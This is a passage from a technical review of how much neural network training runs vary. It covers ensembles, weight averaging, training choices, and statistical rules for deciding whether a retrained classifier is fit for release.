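A team that runs such a search must also know which settings it used, and ordinary checks may miss mistakes. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, changed seeds, library versions, data splits and numbers of cross-validation folds in research code. The projects' own checks caught two of 23 changes, both involving library versions. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 1% to 28%. A check that still passes after the seed changes is not necessarily bad, since a sound result should hold with a different seed, but it can't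 show which seed produced a result.

### Searching without retraining

Seed noise disappears if the search uses one trained network and changes only how or where the network runs. In *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues planned 96 variants, one for each combination of four image classifiers, two conversions between software libraries, four devices and three levels of compiler optimisation, but some would not run.

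Changing the optimisation level altered no predicted labels, although the highest level permits less exact arithmetic. Converting ResNet101 from PyTorch to TFLite, a library for phones and other small devices, changed 37% of the predicted labels. Louloudakis and colleagues attribute this to differences in how libraries implement the same operations. Rounding alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change, and a conversion error is at least as plausible as their explanation. Either way, a team should compare predictions before and after conversion, which takes minutes and needs no labelled data.

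*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) shares four authors with the 2022 proposal but describes a different search. The method looks for a small change to an input that makes a trained network break a stated rule, such as keeping the same label. A verifier calculates a cautious bound on the network's output. If the bound can't prove that the rule holds, the method divides the problem into smaller ones and starts with those most likely to contain a real violation.

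This method was up to 25 and 80 times faster than existing methods on 690 problems with digit and CIFAR-10 networks. Unlike the 2022 search, it can also prove that no violation exists within the stated limits. The proof applies only to the network that was verified, so a team that retrains the network has to verify it again.

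## Reducing the spread and deciding on release

A team that knows how much its training runs vary can try to reduce the variation or allow for it when deciding on release. Fixing the seed only reproduces one of the possible models, without showing that it is a good one. Once the training data change, the same seed will produce a different model, because changing even one bit of one weight can change the outcome of training.

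### Averaging the predictions of several networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained networks. Summers and Dinneen measured its effect for ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 and tested two methods that need only one training run. In a snapshot ensemble, the learning rate falls to zero five times during the run, and the program saves a copy of the network each time. Test-time augmentation averages one network's predictions for flipped or shifted copies of each image.

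| Method | Training runs | Predictions per image | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Ensemble of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 6.9% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.12 | 4.1% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 2.9% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 5 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| Flipped copy | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 8.2% |
| Flips and 81 shifts | 1 | 162 | 0.19 | 6.9% |
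| Snapshot ensemble and flipped copy | 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 5.0% |

The disagreement column is more informative than the spread in accuracy, which may be mostly test-set noise. With 10% error on 10,000 test images, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of 0.30 points. Averaging two networks also raised accuracy by 1.82 points on average, and going from two to four added another 0.89.

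The lower-compute methods worked less well elsewhere. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles reduced disagreement from 20.7% to 14.4% but left the standard deviation of accuracy about the same. On handwritten digits, they had no clear benefit. For a small language model, they reduced disagreement but made next-word predictions slightly worse.

More recent measurements mostly concern average performance. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), five runs of one network on insurance data had an average loss of 0.28939, with a standard deviation of 0.00021, and their ensemble had a loss of 0.28903. Because that loss is convex, the averaged prediction always does at least as well as the runs do on average. Other scores, such as average precision, lack this guarantee. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) averaged three runs of each of six image classifiers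 for childhood pneumonia. Average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose by 0.003 to 0.014 for five of them and fell by 0.001 for the sixth.

### Runs that share a starting point

Averaging helps only to the extent that the networks make different errors. If the errors of N networks have the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

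With five networks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 40%. With a correlation of 0.994, it falls by only 0.5%.

The second figure comes from *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026), which predicted the conductivity and stiffness of materials. Its five runs started from the same pre-trained network, and each produced a slow moving average of its weights that still contained much of the starting weights. The ensemble's error for conductivity was 0.0603. The errors of single runs ranged from 0.0517 to 0.0711, but a team could not have known in advance which run would be best.

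*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found something similar in 15 runs that trained small sets of added weights on the same pre-trained model. The weight changes from different seeds were almost unrelated, but the seed-dependent part of a prediction was only about a tenth of the prediction's size. Comparing weights would have greatly overstated how different these models were.

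A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks, so it takes no more compute to run than one network. The networks have to lie in the same region of low loss, or their average may have high loss. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) made a soup from four runs of a model that ranks search results. The gain was close to the variation between runs, and one soup is not enough to tell whether soups vary less than single models.

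A team training networks from random weights can get a useful ensemble by varying only one source of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights and found that changing either the initial weights or the data order gave most of the benefit.

### Training choices that affect the spread

Jordan found that augmentation during training reduces the variance between runs. Augmentation adds little overhead and is worth keeping wherever the labels are still correct for the altered inputs.

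Tuning the learning rate for accuracy may also reduce the spread. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates, and the rate with the highest average accuracy also had the lowest variance. Summers and Dinneen tried lower learning rates, other optimisers, limits on gradient size and training for up to 2,000 epochs, but none of these reduced the variation.

The evidence for warm-up is less direct. Kwok and colleagues found that extending it from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers between networks, but they did not measure the spread in accuracy. For fine-tuning, Bui and colleagues followed the usual advice of a low learning rate, long training and a corrected optimiser, and still found high variance. A team therefore has to repeat its runs to find out whether the advice worked for its model.

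Stopping at the epoch with the best average score is another reasonable choice. For all four forecasting models that Coakley and Gundersen followed through training, the range between runs was at or near its lowest at that epoch. Stopping there doesn't remove the risk of an unusually bad run, though. NLinear, which had no other safeguard against overfitting, produced the most bad outliers.

Pre-trained weights seem to reduce the spread most, but the experiment on photographs of flowers doesn't establish that they made the networks more consistent in quality. The standard deviation of ViT-B/16's accuracy was 1.16 points from random weights and 0.18 from pre-trained ones, but the optimiser and training length also differed. Pre-training clearly made the networks better, and average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 99.6%, which left few errors and so little room for variation. Independent errors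 on the 1,020 test images could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.51 points in the first case and 0.21 in the second, so test-set noise alone could explain both results.

### From a forecast to a chance of failure

Suppose a company retrains a classifier every month and needs at least 85% accuracy on new data. Its forecast is 88%, the between-run standard deviation is 1.0 point, and the forecasting method's error in back-tests had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the two are independent and roughly normal, their variances add:

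√(1.0² + 2.5²) = 2.69 points

The margin of 3 points is 1.11 standard deviations, which leaves a 13% chance that the next model falls short. Removing all the spread between runs would lower that chance only to 11.5%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the forecast. Raising average accuracy by one point, as an ensemble might, would lower it to about 7% even if the spread stayed the same.

The spread matters more over many retrainings. Suppose the forecast is wrong by the same amount every month, but each new model varies independently. The chance that at least one of twelve models falls below 85% is then about 30%, compared with 11.5% with no spread. A company that can't tolerate one bad month has a much stronger reason to pay for an ensemble.

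The 1.0-point spread should measure real differences between models on data like the target data, excluding test-set noise. If the back-tests compared forecasts with single runs, the 2.5-point forecast error already includes the spread, so the company shouldn't add it again. If past forecasts were too high on average, the company should first subtract the average excess from the new forecast. If there were only five back-tests, the true forecast error could be as large as 7 points, which would raise the chance of falling short to about a third.

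The normal curve also leaves out collapsed runs. If one retraining in a hundred collapses, the chance of a bad model rises by nearly a percentage point. Testing every new model on labelled source data should catch most collapsed models before release.

### What 400 labels add

The company could instead label 400 random target items and test the model it intends to release. If 88% of the predictions are correct, the standard error is

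√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) = 1.6 points

Ignoring the earlier forecast, this leaves about a 3% chance that the model's true accuracy is below 85%.

| What the company relies on | Combined standard deviation (points) | Chance of falling below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, for the next retrained model | 2.7 | 13% |
| Forecast, with no between-run spread | 2.5 | 11.5% |
| 400 labels, for the model tested | 1.6 | 3% |
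| 400 labels, for the next retrained model | 2.2 | 8% |

Between-run spread doesn't belong in the third row because the model is already trained and the labels are used to measure it directly. It belongs in the last row twice, once for the model tested and once for its successor, since either could be better or worse than average. A forecast also needs the spread added if it is based on the average of many runs, even when the model already exists, but not if it is based on direct measurement of the chosen model.

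The same 400 labelled items can also be used to test five runs, which would show whether the chosen run is typical.

A release rule should state the acceptable risk before anyone sees the result. If the company accepts a 5% chance of falling short, by the same calculation it needs at least 351 correct answers out of 400. A model whose true accuracy is 88% would pass this test only about 59% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the company would need 868 correct answers, and the same model would pass about 89% of the time. The company should fix the number of labels in advance, because labelling a few more items after each failure until the model passes would let weak models through.

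### When to distrust a forecast

Some warning signs make the calculated 13% meaningless, because the back-tested error no longer applies:

- The shift is unlike any in the back-tests. Forecasts can then be far less accurate, as those from average thresholded confidence were on new subgroups. With an error of 10 points instead of 2.5, the company's chance of falling short would be 38%.
- Methods disagree. If confidence gives 88% and agreement between models gives 79%, at least one method's assumption has failed, and averaging the two won't repair it. Agreement is less informative, because a shared shortcut can mislead both.
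- A few source examples carry most of the weight in importance weighting, or the points for agreement between models don't form a line.
- Someone has changed the definition of a label, or a software fault has altered the recorded inputs.
- An important subgroup is too small to measure. If only 20 of the 400 labelled items come from older patients, the standard error for that group at 88% accuracy is 7.3 points.

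In any of these cases, it is safer to label target data before release, with extra items from the small subgroup. If that is impossible, the company could hold the model back or have people check its predictions at first.

### Checking the forecast after release

The company should record each forecast and its expected error before release, then label a new random sample every month. Labelling only complaints or low-confidence predictions would give a biased estimate of accuracy. With 400 labels, the difference between the forecast and the measured accuracy should have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. A result below 82% would therefore suggest that the forecast was less reliable than expected from the back-tests. Over time, these comparisons give a better estimate of the forecasting error than the original 2.5 points.

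Some checks don't need labels and can run every day. The company can track missing values, the distribution of each input, the share of predictions in each class and the model's average confidence. It can also measure how often each new model disagrees with the previous one on a fixed set of inputs, which shows how many customers would get a different answer. None of these checks reliably detects concept drift, so they can't replace the monthly labels.

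When accuracy falls, testing the old and new models on the same fresh labels helps to find the cause. If both do worse than before, the data have probably changed. If only the new model does worse, the company can retrain it on the same data with several other seeds. If most of those seeds give better results, that would suggest the original seed was unlucky, while similar results would suggest a problem with the new training data. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the items, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points with 400 labels. That is enough to detect a gap of about three points, but detecting a one-point gap would take several thousand labels.
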